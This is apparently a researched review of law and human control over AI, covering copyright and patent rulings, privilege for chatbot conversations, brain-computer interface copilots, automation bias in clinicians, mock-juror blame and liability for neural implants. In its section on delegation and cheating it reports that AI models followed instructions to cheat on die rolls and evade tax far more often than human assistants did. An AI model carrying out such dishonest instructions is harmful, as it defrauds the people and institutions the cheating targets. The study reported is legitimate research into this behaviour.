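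Allen argues that the office applies a double standard, because photographers own the copyright in pictures that depended heavily on chance. The government replies that his prompts conveyed ideas and Midjourney determined how they were expressed. Allen's comparison has some force, since a photographer can capture a bird crossing the sun without having planned it. But the photographer chose the position, the moment and the frame, and the camera recorded what was there. Allen's six hundred prompts show persistence, and perhaps taste in rejecting bad results, but they don't show which features of the final picture he determined.

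Ankit Sahni's case may be stronger. Sahni photographed a sunset and had AI software render the photograph in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. His company sued in May 2026 after the office refused registration. His photograph remains visible in the result, which makes it hard to say what he should disclaim. If either man wins, the court might only require the office to look more closely at the facts. Other countries have different rules. According to Reed Smith, UK law can give copyright to whoever made the necessary arrangements for a work, and China has recognised that some AI-generated images may qualify for copyright.

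In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that an inventor under US patent law must be a human being. In its 2024 guidance, the US Patent and Trademark Office treated AI assistance somewhat like joint invention and asked whether a person had contributed significantly. It withdrew that approach in November 2025 and now compares AI systems to laboratory equipment. It asks only whether a person conceived the invention, meaning that the person had a "definite and permanent idea" of the complete, working invention.

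A chemist who uses AI to reach such an idea can therefore patent the whole invention, with no reduction for the AI's help. If the software produced the complete molecule and the chemist only recognised that it was useful, the chemist may not be able to patent it. These cases will be difficult to tell apart, because conception happens in someone's head and the patent office generally presumes that applicants have named the right inventors.

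### Whether conversations with an AI system are confidential

Thinking through a problem with an AI system creates a written record. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) decided whether prosecutors could read such a record. Bradley Heppner was a businessman accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. His lawyers had not asked him to do this. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges.

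Heppner relied on two protections. One was attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff held that Claude is not a lawyer, and that the exchanges were not confidential because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company collect them, train on them and disclose them to others. Heppner also could not make the documents privileged by later giving them to his lawyers. Any privileged information he had typed in lost its protection, as it would have if he had told a stranger.

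The other protection is the work product doctrine, which shields material prepared for litigation. Rakoff read it as protecting lawyers' thinking, so it did not cover what a client wrote on his own initiative. But he suggested that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have functioned like an accountant or other professional whose work for a lawyer is protected by the privilege.

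On the day Rakoff ruled from the bench, a magistrate judge in Detroit reached the opposite result on work product. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, the judge protected the AI-assisted work of a woman representing herself in an employment case. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* quotes the judge's reasoning that AI platforms are "tools, not persons", so using one does not disclose anything to an opponent. A Colorado court agreed in March in *Morgan v. V2X*, but according to Akin, it made the plaintiff name his AI tool and restricted how he could use such tools.

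The decisions differ partly because their facts do, though Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* (2026) treats them as conflicting. Warner and Morgan were civil litigants without lawyers, and the federal civil rules protect material a party prepares. Heppner was a criminal defendant who had lawyers but did not involve them. It is unclear how the protection applies to a person in a civil dispute who has a lawyer but asks an AI system for help without telling that lawyer.

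Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, argue that Rakoff's ruling is flawed and threatens the legal help that AI tools can offer. They ask whether a defendant who speaks to a lawyer through an AI translator would also lose attorney-client privilege. A person with a speech implant could face a similar question if a company's servers turned their brain signals into words. A court would probably protect that conversation, because the person is talking to a lawyer and needs the device to do it, but an opponent could use Rakoff's reasoning about privacy policies to argue against protection.

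### Blame for the whole, rights in a part

These cases seem to treat people who work with AI unfairly, holding them responsible for the whole joint product but giving them rights in only the human part. Allen's case comes closest to this. If his picture had defamed somebody, he would have been responsible for publishing all of it, including the parts the Copyright Office says he does not own.

Other examples do not fit this pattern. McGee bore only two-thirds of the fault. A chemist who conceives an invention with AI's help can own the whole patent, and Warner kept her exchanges private. The defendant in *Heppner* lost because of whom he had shared his thoughts with, not because a machine had written part of the text.

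People are sometimes held liable for AI output but denied copyright in it, because only liability has to fall on a person or company. Software cannot pay damages, so someone else must. If the copyright office refuses copyright, the material can go without an owner and the public is free to use it.

The treatment of control is harder to defend. The Copyright Office counts the unpredictability of AI against a user's claim to be an author, but under UNCITRAL's Model Law, a user cannot escape attribution of a contract just because the result was unexpected. These positions are compatible if responsibility requires only a choice to take a risk, while authorship requires control over the details. For example, someone who lights a bonfire on a windy day is responsible for damage to a neighbour's shed, even though they did not control how the fire spread.

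That explanation holds only if the person chose the risk. Allen chose Midjourney, and the lawyers in Charlotin's database mostly seem to have chosen their own tools. Vasquez took the job, but Uber decided how the car would brake and how many people would watch it. The radiologist did not choose her hospital's software either. If she cannot realistically refuse to use it, the explanation applies better to the hospital than to her.

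## Experiments on human control and on blame

After something goes wrong, courts work out how much control a person had, often from incomplete records. Experimenters can turn an AI system's help on and off, or make its advice wrong on purpose, and measure what changes. They can also give hundreds of people versions of an accident story that differ in one detail and ask who is to blame.

### How the BCI copilot divides the work

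The camera-fed helper in the robotic arm scenario comes from a study that Johannes Lee and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in September 2025. The participant wears a cap of electrodes, and two programs help move a cursor or robotic arm. The first is a decoder, which turns brain signals into movement. According to a review, *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a neural network extracts features from the signals, and a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating movement from noisy measurements, uses those features to predict and correct the movement the user intends. The second program is the camera-fed helper, called a copilot, which infers the user's goal and helps move the cursor or arm towards it.

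Four people took part, three without motor impairments and one paralysed from the waist down, according to UCLA Samueli. They moved a cursor to eight targets, holding it on each for at least half a second, and used a robotic arm to move four blocks to set positions on a table. With the copilot, the unimpaired participants hit cursor targets at 2.1 times their unaided rate and the paralysed participant at 3.9 times his. He could not complete the block task without the copilot, but with it he had a 93% success rate and finished in about six and a half minutes.

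In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández pointed out that the study had one patient and no control group, and that its tasks did not simulate daily life. The results don't establish his view that the copilot helps "without taking control away from the user". The man failed alone and succeeded 93% of the time with help, so the software did much of the execution. He may have kept the choice of which block to move, but with only four blocks on the table, a program could guess his choice from little information. The review lists environments with unknown targets as a subject for future research.

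A better test of control would include trials in which the user has a goal the copilot does not predict, such as leaving the cup where it is. High success rates on goals it does predict do not show how often it would override other goals.

### Whether users feel in control

Psychologists call the feeling of controlling something the sense of agency. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, measured how it changes as a robot helps more. Twenty-four people used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards objects. Software blended the direction of each command with the direction the robot had calculated:

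$$a_{output} = \alpha \cdot a_{robot} + (1-\alpha) \cdot a_{user}$$

When α is 0, the person steers alone. When α is 1, the robot chooses the direction, and the person decides only whether the arm moves and how fast. Participants rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm" at five levels of α. As α rose, their ratings fell and the arm's path became shorter. Across the trials, the correlation between felt control and path length was 0.52, so people tended to feel more in control when the arm took a less efficient route.

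The arm moved only while the participant was using the joystick, so participants could stop it at every setting by letting go. Their sense of control still fell. A stop button may therefore give users real power to prevent an accident without making the movement feel like their own.

In another part of the experiment, participants set α themselves with a dial. The average setting was at or near 0.5 in 54% of trials, but the dial started at 0.5, so this is weak evidence of what people want. Collier and colleagues also warn against applying their results directly to disabled users. They cite an earlier study in which people with spinal cord injuries were, on average, more satisfied steering a robot manually than letting it act alone, although steering took more effort.

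They calculated the angle between the direction the user commanded and the direction the arm took, and found that users felt less in control when the angle was larger. If a robotic arm recorded this angle, its log could help a court determine whether the arm was following the man's command when it hit his visitor or had turned sharply away from it. However, the angle may be less accurate with a BCI, which has to estimate the user's command, than with a joystick, which registers it exactly.

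People's own reports are a poor substitute for such a log. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (2015), Evans, Gale and colleagues trained 15 healthy people to move a cursor left or right by imagining clasping one hand. The researchers then secretly delayed the cursor by up to 3.75 seconds, reversed it, or moved it at random. After each trial, they asked participants whether they had felt in control.

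When the cursor followed the brain signal without delay, participants said yes 84% of the time. This fell to 58% with the longest delay, and to between 20% and 34% when the researchers reversed the cursor. Participants also said yes in 39% of the random trials, when their brain activity had no effect. Their answers depended on how often the cursor happened to go the way they wanted. How well they had produced the trained brain signal explained only 0.07% of the remaining variation. *Mine Works Better* lists other experiments in which people felt that they controlled sham feedback.

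Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, analysed similar data from a man with an implant. His arms and legs were paralysed, and the system moved his hand by stimulating its muscles. The researchers sometimes produced the opposite of the movement he had attempted, or showed him the opposite on a virtual hand. After each trial they asked, "Was it you who generated the movement?" He nearly always said yes when what he felt and what he saw both matched his attempt, and no when neither did. When only one matched, his answer was related to the timing of a brain rhythm about a quarter of a second before the movement. The data come from one man, but they suggest that a user could give different testimony about two accidents with the same command and movement.

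The man with the robotic arm would therefore probably say that he moved the arm when it picked up the cup, but not when it broke his visitor's wrist. He could be sincere both times. A court should give his account some weight as evidence of what he wanted, but much less as evidence of what the software did.

In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces*, seven people used a headset from Emotiv, the company Girardi sued in Chile. All reported only partial or low control, and one said, "I'm just not sure if sometimes the computer didn't do it."

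### Sentences that software helps to produce

Speech is a better test, because a speaker can compare the output with what they meant to say. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with ALS, a disease that progressively paralyses the body, who used a speech implant at home for nearly two years. With no researchers present, he communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, and he kept a full-time job. He labelled 92% of the sentences as at least mostly correct.

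That is strong evidence that most of the sentences were his, although it comes from one man. The other 8% is more than 14,000 sentences, and a "mostly correct" sentence can be missing the word "not". If he sometimes accepted a fluent sentence that was only close to what he meant, his rating could not reveal it. In separate tests, the researchers told him which words to say, so they could check the results themselves, and word accuracy was above 99%.

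*The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* explains that language models in speech BCIs help shape the output in ways the user does not control. Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t put words in my mouth*, found that hearing speech can falsely activate a BCI. If a user overhears a conversation, the device might therefore produce something the user never tried to say, which is a good reason not to treat its log as a transcript.

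*Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) reports that people who rely on electronic speech aids accepted less control over their words if it let them deliver a joke in time. But according to *Why So Serious?* (2024), they also worry that if they use AI-generated replies, listeners will think they are unable to communicate or unwilling to make the effort.

*I, Robot?* (2025), a first-person account of building a personalised speech aid, describes a subtler loss. The author avoided swear words and certain jokes while recording speech for the AI model, and later removed expressions that felt unsafe to delegate. Although the author had approved every omission, the resulting model reflected only the "good" part of the author's identity.

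### People who check AI advice

The usual justification for human oversight is that a person and an AI system together will make fewer mistakes than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They tended to fall short of the better one in decision tasks and when the AI system alone outperformed the person.

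*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that most of them overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling participants afterwards whether they had been right. Explanations of the AI's advice were associated with better results with this feedback and worse results without it. This compares different studies, so other differences between them may explain the pattern. If the lack of feedback is the cause, explanations could worsen the radiologist's decisions, because a radiologist may not learn about a missed tumour for months, if ever.

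*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the experiment closest to her situation, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

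Training doctors in the weaknesses of AI does not stop its errors from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

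This result is a warning about Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which relies partly on overseers being aware of automation bias. The average also includes the three cases with good advice, so the drop on the other three was probably larger. However, the trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have unaided.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 dermatology physicians answered each question alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

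The citations strongly affected which answers the physicians abandoned. When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. Green had noted that reviewers may do better if they record a judgement before seeing the software's suggestion. These physicians always did so, yet they often switched to a wrong answer that seemed to have support. The researchers did not assign the apparent support at random, though, so the questions where wrong answers had plausible sources may have been harder.

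*AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier randomised study in which visual explanations also failed to protect clinicians from biased advice. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more when advice is harder to check independently, as it is for the radiologist.

Other trials are more encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. Across 5,264 AI-assisted readings, they corrected 477 diagnoses they had got wrong unaided and replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's incorrect one in only 12.

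| Readers | How often the AI was wrong | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 radiologists, mammograms | 12 of 40, after 10 correct suggestions | Correct ratings fell from about 80% to between 20% and 46% when it was wrong |
| 44 doctors in Pakistan, written cases | 3 of 6, planted | Average score 14 points lower |
| 46 dermatology physicians, exam-style questions | About 1 in 8 | They abandoned 17 of 48 right answers when it was wrong |
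| Pathologists, lung tissue | 120 of 5,264 | 12 readings went from right to wrong by following it |

The frequency of errors explains part of the difference. The lung software was wrong in 2.3% of readings, so it could rarely mislead anyone. Its errors were also natural, and natural errors tend to occur in cases that people find hard too. The pathologists agreed with the wrong AI diagnosis 93 times, and in 81 of those cases they had also been wrong without it.

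Those 81 cases bear on whether the radiologist would have caught the tumour without the label. In the lung trial the radiologist would usually have missed it anyway, while in the Dratsch experiment the radiologist would usually have caught it. Radiologists can therefore sign off on the same wrong label for different reasons, and a court would need evidence about the particular software, not about automation bias in general.

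Human review can also catch errors. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the responses of AMIE, an experimental medical AI model from Google. When cardiologists supervised AMIE, they usually noticed the fabrications, and the combination made fewer errors overall. Many of the fabrications were mild, such as assuming the patient's sex, which a specialist can check against the case file. Seniority also seems to help. In a small simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found much less automation bias among residents with more radiology training.

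It is less clear that the doctor adds much to a very good system. *AI Consilium* also cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors using AI did better than doctors using conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but did not clearly do better than the AI alone. All of these trials concern medicine, so they are weaker evidence about a manager who has to corroborate a recommended dismissal.

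### Delegation and cheating

A person who delegates a task has less control over how it is done, and may prefer that. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants reported ten die rolls and earned one cent per point. Honest reports paid 35 cents on average, and reporting a six every time paid 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program to do it. In the first study, with 597 people, the researchers decided who delegated. In the second, with 801, those offered a program could choose whether to use it. The two studies had almost the same results.

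| How people reported | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | Every report matched the roll | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | Every rule matched the roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | The honest set, out of three | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | The accuracy end, out of seven settings | About 15% |

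The last figure doesn't mean that 85% of people set out to commit fraud. Someone who set the dial at random would have counted as honest one time in seven, or 14%, and the five middle settings all counted as partial cheating. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead, and when they changed the labels on the dial, so people do seem to ask for more dishonesty when they don't have to state it explicitly.

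This complicates the usual link between control and responsibility. The people with the dial had the least say over which rolls the program would falsify, but they had chosen profit over accuracy. If a court excused users because they had not chosen the steps, it would reward them for giving vague instructions. The shopper's case is different because she asked for ink and had nothing to gain from forty useless cartridges.

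In a later study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human assistants and for AI models. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked for no more of it from the machines than from the humans. The difference was also small in a version about tax evasion, where participants intended the machines to declare 82.9% of their income and the humans 85.0%.

The AI models followed instructions to cheat fully much more often than human assistants did. The models carried out about 95% of these instructions in the die task and 60% in the tax task, while the humans carried out only about 25% to 40%, although they lost money by refusing. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban added to the end of the user's message. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, so these rates are a poor guide to current AI agents, but the findings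 about what people ask for should remain useful for longer.

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation made people behave better in a game in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. This result may differ from the die-roll results partly because cheating on die rolls benefits only the person who delegates.

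People may also feel detached from what a computer does for them, even when they accept that they caused it. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026), 50 participants pressed a key, a synthetic voice announced "left" or "right", and a game character moved that way to win or lose points. The researchers measured felt control indirectly by asking participants to estimate short intervals, because an action and its result seem closer together in time when people feel they caused the result. Participants showed this effect for the voice but not for the character's movement.

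When asked directly, however, participants mostly said they had caused the movement if they had chosen its direction with an arrow key, and mostly denied it if they had pressed the space bar and the computer had chosen. The experiment used no AI, and nearly everyone who could choose a direction chose the one that won points. Didion and colleagues therefore measured when people take credit for a gain, and people may be less ready to say they caused a loss. If the result carries over to AI agents, a shopper who named the exact cartridge would see the order as her own more readily than one who just asked for ink.

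### Whom mock jurors blame

Price, Gerke and Cohen had argued that a doctor who follows unusual AI advice takes the greater legal risk. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this claim on a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each person read one of four stories in which an AI system recommended standard or non-standard treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm.

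The doctor was seen as less liable for accepting the AI's advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. Rejecting advice to give non-standard care, and giving the usual treatment instead, did not similarly reduce perceived liability. Jurors might therefore be more tolerant of unusual AI advice than the legal analysis suggests. The study provides little evidence about control, though, because the doctor was equally free to choose in all four stories.

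Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, tested a situation closer to the case of the missed tumour. They gave 1,334 American adults a story about a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. In some versions the radiologist had no AI, in others the AI also missed the problem, and in others the AI found it but the radiologist disagreed.

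| Share siding with the patient | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |

Participants were clearly harsher when the radiologist had overruled a correct AI. They were not significantly more lenient when the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist than when there was no AI. Participants who were told how often the AI was wrong tended to be more lenient, so a defence lawyer would have good reason to present its error rates.

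Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine. If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. If both did, participants blamed the machine less than the human. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore be too lenient towards defective automated cars.

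Most participants in these studies read a short story alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other. The differences between versions of a story are therefore more informative than the percentages, and the 73% is not a forecast of how often patients would win.

### Whether people blame those with the least control

A stronger version of the moral crumple zone idea is that people blame the human most when the human has least control. The radiology studies allow a rough test of this, because one set measures how well people perform and the other how harshly outsiders judge them.

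The experiments contradict the stronger version of the claim. In the Dratsch experiment, radiologists did worst when the software's suggestion was wrong, but in Bernstein's study, the smallest share of people sided with the patient when the AI was wrong. People blamed the radiologist most when the AI had found the problem, which was when the radiologist had the most help.

The evidence still supports a weaker claim, that mock jurors seem to make little allowance for how strongly bad advice influences professionals. Wrong suggestions reduced the radiologists' accuracy by between 37 and 60 percentage points in the Dratsch experiment. A wrong AI reduced the share of mock jurors siding with the patient by only six points for the brain bleed and about two for the cancer, and neither difference was statistically significant. The two experiments used different tasks, so the effect sizes are only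 loosely comparable. Jurors may not know how strong the influence is, or they may know and think that a professional has a duty to resist it. An expert witness could correct only a lack of knowledge.

The driving study gives more support to the crumple zone idea, since people were more lenient towards the machine when both had failed. But Awad and colleagues described the human's failure to intervene as a mistake, which implies that the human could have intervened. The story did not vary how long the driver had been idle or how much warning the car gave, though Uber's decisions affected both in the Vasquez case. Participants may have been lenient towards machines in general, without considering control.

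For AI agents, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* measured judgements about cause, not blame. The BCI experiments measured only how users judge their own control, but a jury of other people would judge the man with the robotic arm.

A direct test would measure control and blame in the same situation. Researchers could have radiologists read scans with a wrong label under generous and tight time limits, and record how many catch the tumour. They could then ask mock jurors to judge a radiologist who missed it under each limit. If the share of competent radiologists who caught the tumour fell from 80% under the generous limit to 20% under the tight one, but the jurors' verdicts hardly changed, that would be good evidence that people hold the human responsible regardless of control. If jurors shifted the blame to the hospital that set the limit, the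 worry about scapegoats would look exaggerated, at least when jurors are told who set it.

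## Legal analysis and patient cases on neural implants

Mock jurors have judged radiologists and drivers, but no court seems to have ruled on an injury caused by a brain-controlled robotic arm. Courts have had few opportunities to do so. Silverman reports that Neuralink announced in November 2026 that it had worked with more than 30 participants, and the company's *Clinical Trials* page still lists control of a robotic arm as a subject of research. Legal scholars have therefore had to reason from hypothetical accidents. Evidence about how implants affect their users is better, because doctors have treated patients with deep brain stimulation for decades.

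### AI-assisted implants in 2026

*Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) identifies two main uses of AI in implants: decoding speech and adjusting deep brain stimulation. In one speech system, a neural network processes 192 channels of brain signals in steps of 50 milliseconds and estimates which speech sound the user is trying to make. A language model then turns these estimates into sentences at 62 words a minute.

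Neuralink is running trials of device control and speech decoding, and plans one on restoring vision. In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let patients in a trial of Paradromics' Connexus implant connect their own laptops, tablets and phones without separate approval for each device, according to *FDA expands device compatibility for Paradromics' brain-computer interface* (Shryock, 2026). This is convenient for patients, but if a command goes wrong, the fault could now also lie in a device that Paradromics did not make.

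The German company CorTec says that one of its implants both stimulated a stroke patient's brain to help him recover movement and let him control a computer. Alexander quotes its chief executive's claim that this is the first documented case of one implant doing both, in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*. Most legal analysis treats devices that carry out commands separately from devices that stimulate the brain, and a combined implant would raise both sets of legal questions.

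### Whether a BCI command is a voluntary act

If the man with the robotic arm were charged with assaulting his visitor, prosecutors would normally have to prove a guilty act and a guilty state of mind, as they would for other serious offences. In *Are BMI Prosthetics Uncontrollable Frankensteinian Monsters?*, Weinberger and Greenbaum cite the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who defined a voluntary act as a willed contraction of a muscle, but the man did not contract any muscle.

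It would be absurd to conclude that BCI users cannot commit crimes. Allan McCay, a criminal law scholar in Sydney, imagines someone who moves a cursor by thinking about waving a hand, and uses it to upload another person's intimate images without consent. ACS, the Australian Computer Society, describes several candidates for the voluntary act in McCay's example:

- The act could be imagining the wave, but that is hard to separate from the guilty state of mind.
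- It could be the firing of particular neurons, but a court would then have to decide what happens if the device malfunctions.
- It could be the passage of a signal through the device, if the device counts as part of the person. It would then be unclear where the person ends.

Imagining the wave seems the best candidate for the user's act. McCay's difficulty is manageable because a user can imagine waving without wishing to publish the images, for instance while daydreaming about waving to a friend. *When Thinking is Doing* likewise recommends broadening the legal definition of action beyond "willed bodily movement" and treating most BCI acts like any others, except for some whose results the user could not control or foresee.

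The robotic arm falls within that exception. *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* treats an action as intentional only if the person's intention accurately represents the movement and the person guides how it is carried out. The man intended to reach for a cup, but the software guided the arm into his visitor, so the blow meets neither condition. A charge of intentional assault should fail even if a court accepts that he performed a voluntary act. Recklessness would be a more realistic charge if he knew the arm had swerved towards people before.

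### Devices that act before a conscious decision

Weinberger and Greenbaum describe two ways a device could act ahead of its user. One is by predicting the user's next movement. If a user nearly always makes movement C after movements A and B, the software may learn to add C by itself, which saves the user tiring mental effort. But when the user wants to do D instead, the software may treat the signal for D as noise, or start C before the signal arrives.

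Surgeons can place electrodes in the posterior parietal cortex, a part of the brain that helps plan movements. Signals from this area can make a robotic arm move more smoothly, but Weinberger and Greenbaum argue that the arm might then move before its user is aware of having decided anything. With an ordinary arm, people can apparently cancel a movement that the brain has begun to prepare until about a fifth of a second before it starts. A device that acts on the brain's plan could take away this veto. *Volition and control in law and in brain science* explains that the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet thought the veto might be all that conscious intention contributes.

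Something like this may have happened to Nancy Smith, who lost the use of her limbs in a car crash and later played simple tunes through an implant by imagining a keyboard. According to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?*, it seemed to her as if the piano played itself. This is one person's impression, and the experiments on the feeling of control give good reason not to treat such impressions as measurements.

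Weinberger and Greenbaum go too far in suggesting that such an implant would remove the "last shred" of free control over everything done through it. The user still decides whether to switch the arm on, and a designer could restore the veto by adding a short delay. Ordinary action is also less deliberate than they imply. A driver may brake before consciously deciding to, and courts readily treat that as the driver's act.

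The defence of automatism covers people who acted without conscious control. In 1992, Canada's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of Kenneth Parks, who had killed his mother-in-law, apparently while sleepwalking. The man with the arm was awake, so his case is not typical, but the reason for the defence applies to him if the arm's log shows that the software selected the movement and he had no time to stop it.

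He could lose the defence of automatism if he had been at fault earlier. In the English case *Kay v Butterworth*, a driver fell asleep and hit a column of soldiers. The judge held that a driver who feels drowsy should stop. Similarly, someone whose arm has been moving before he intends it to all week should not use it next to a guest. Automatism would therefore be a much more convincing defence for the arm's first unexpected swerve than for one that came after several others.

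### Negligence and the user's precautions

Someone harmed by a movement made through a brain-computer interface (BCI) is more likely to sue the user than to see the user prosecuted. *Legal Liabilities of Users of Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Bublitz, Wolkenstein and colleagues, 2018) concludes that existing principles, mainly from continental European law, mostly fill any responsibility gap that BCIs create. It argues that users will usually be responsible even if a computer controlled the harmful movement and had taught itself how to do so. Using a machine that "may foreseeably produce unforeseeable consequences" is enough for negligence. For civil claims, the paper favours strict liability.

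This is a direct reply to Matthias, who thought nobody could justly be held responsible for a learning machine's unpredictable actions. Many in the field seem to agree with the reply. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* cites a survey in which most BCI researchers held users responsible for what they do through a device. It also describes scholars who compare BCI users to drivers or dog owners, and others who would treat an unintended movement as a flaw in the product. The dog is the better comparison because, like the device, it has behaviour of its own. But unlike most dog owners, BCI users may lose a basic physical ability, such as picking up a cup, if they give up the device.

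Bublitz and colleagues recognise the problem and, citing the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, suggest reconsidering negligence liability for devices that restore lost abilities. They also note that it may be impossible to tell whether the person or the BCI started a movement. *Use of Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces in Pediatric Neurosurgery* adds that electrical fields outside the brain can interfere with decoding, so the cause may be neither the person nor the BCI. Strict liability would compensate the visitor despite this uncertainty, but a paralysed man who may have done nothing wrong would have to pay.

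Kiel-Chisholm (2024), in *Applying the Brain-Computer Interface Discourse to Negligence*, works through an example under Australian law. A driver with brain-controlled prosthetic legs fails to give way at an intersection and hits another car. Kiel-Chisholm assumes that the legs meet the regulator's requirements, which sets product liability aside. The driver is negligent only if the risk was foreseeable and not insignificant, and if a reasonable person would have taken precautions against it. To decide about precautions, the court weighs four things:

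- how probable the harm was without them
- how serious it was likely to be
- how burdensome the precautions were
- how useful the risky activity was to society

Kiel-Chisholm applies the ordinary standard of care to a driver with a neural implant, because Australia's highest court holds learner drivers to the standard of competent ones. A court could instead compare the driver with a reasonable person who has the same device, since courts already adjust the standard for children and some disabled people.

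He lists nine ways the braking could have gone wrong. For example, the decoder might miss the command to brake or mistake it for a command to accelerate, the leg might respond too slowly, or its sensors might fail to report that the foot had missed the pedal. He concludes that harm is foreseeable and that the driver should train with the legs, learn their limits, leave time to try something else, and use hand controls if the manufacturer supplies them.

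Only an engineer could fix most of those nine failures, and no training lets a driver correct a misread signal in the last half-second. Kiel-Chisholm's precautions matter mainly because they shift the question to the driver's earlier decision to take the car out. The useful precautions for the man with the robotic arm also come early.

| Precaution | When he could take it | Would it have saved the wrist? |
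|---|---|---|
| Learning how and when the arm errs | Before using it at home | Only if it led him to take another precaution |
| Choosing a slower or less automatic setting | When the visitor arrived | Probably, if the manufacturer lets him change it |
| Asking her to sit out of reach | When she arrived | Yes, unless she leaned in without warning |
| Switching the arm off | As she leaned in | Only if he had time and a switch he could work |

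The last precaution is difficult for him to take because he cannot press a button with his hands, and a stop command sent through the implant depends on the same decoder that may be making the mistake. He was probably not negligent if the clinic had trained him, he had chosen a cautious setting and she leaned in suddenly, but turning up the speed to impress her would probably have been negligent.

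### Stimulation that changes mood or restraint

Deep brain stimulation helps most people who receive it, but doctors have occasionally reported abnormally high mood and hypersexuality in patients. The New Yorker's *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* describes a woman who felt fifteen years younger after treatment and ruptured a disc trying to lift a pool table. Another woman became impulsive and walked ten kilometres to an appointment nine days after surgery. Her family told her they grieved for the person she had been.

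The same article cites a 2006 French study. Two years after surgery, 65% of patients had experienced a breakdown in their marriage or relationship and 64% wanted to leave their careers, although their intellect was unchanged and their anxiety was no worse. These figures cannot show that stimulation itself changed anyone's character. Frederic Gilbert, a philosopher who interviews implant patients, suspects that some couples had built their relationship around the illness and could not adjust when it receded.

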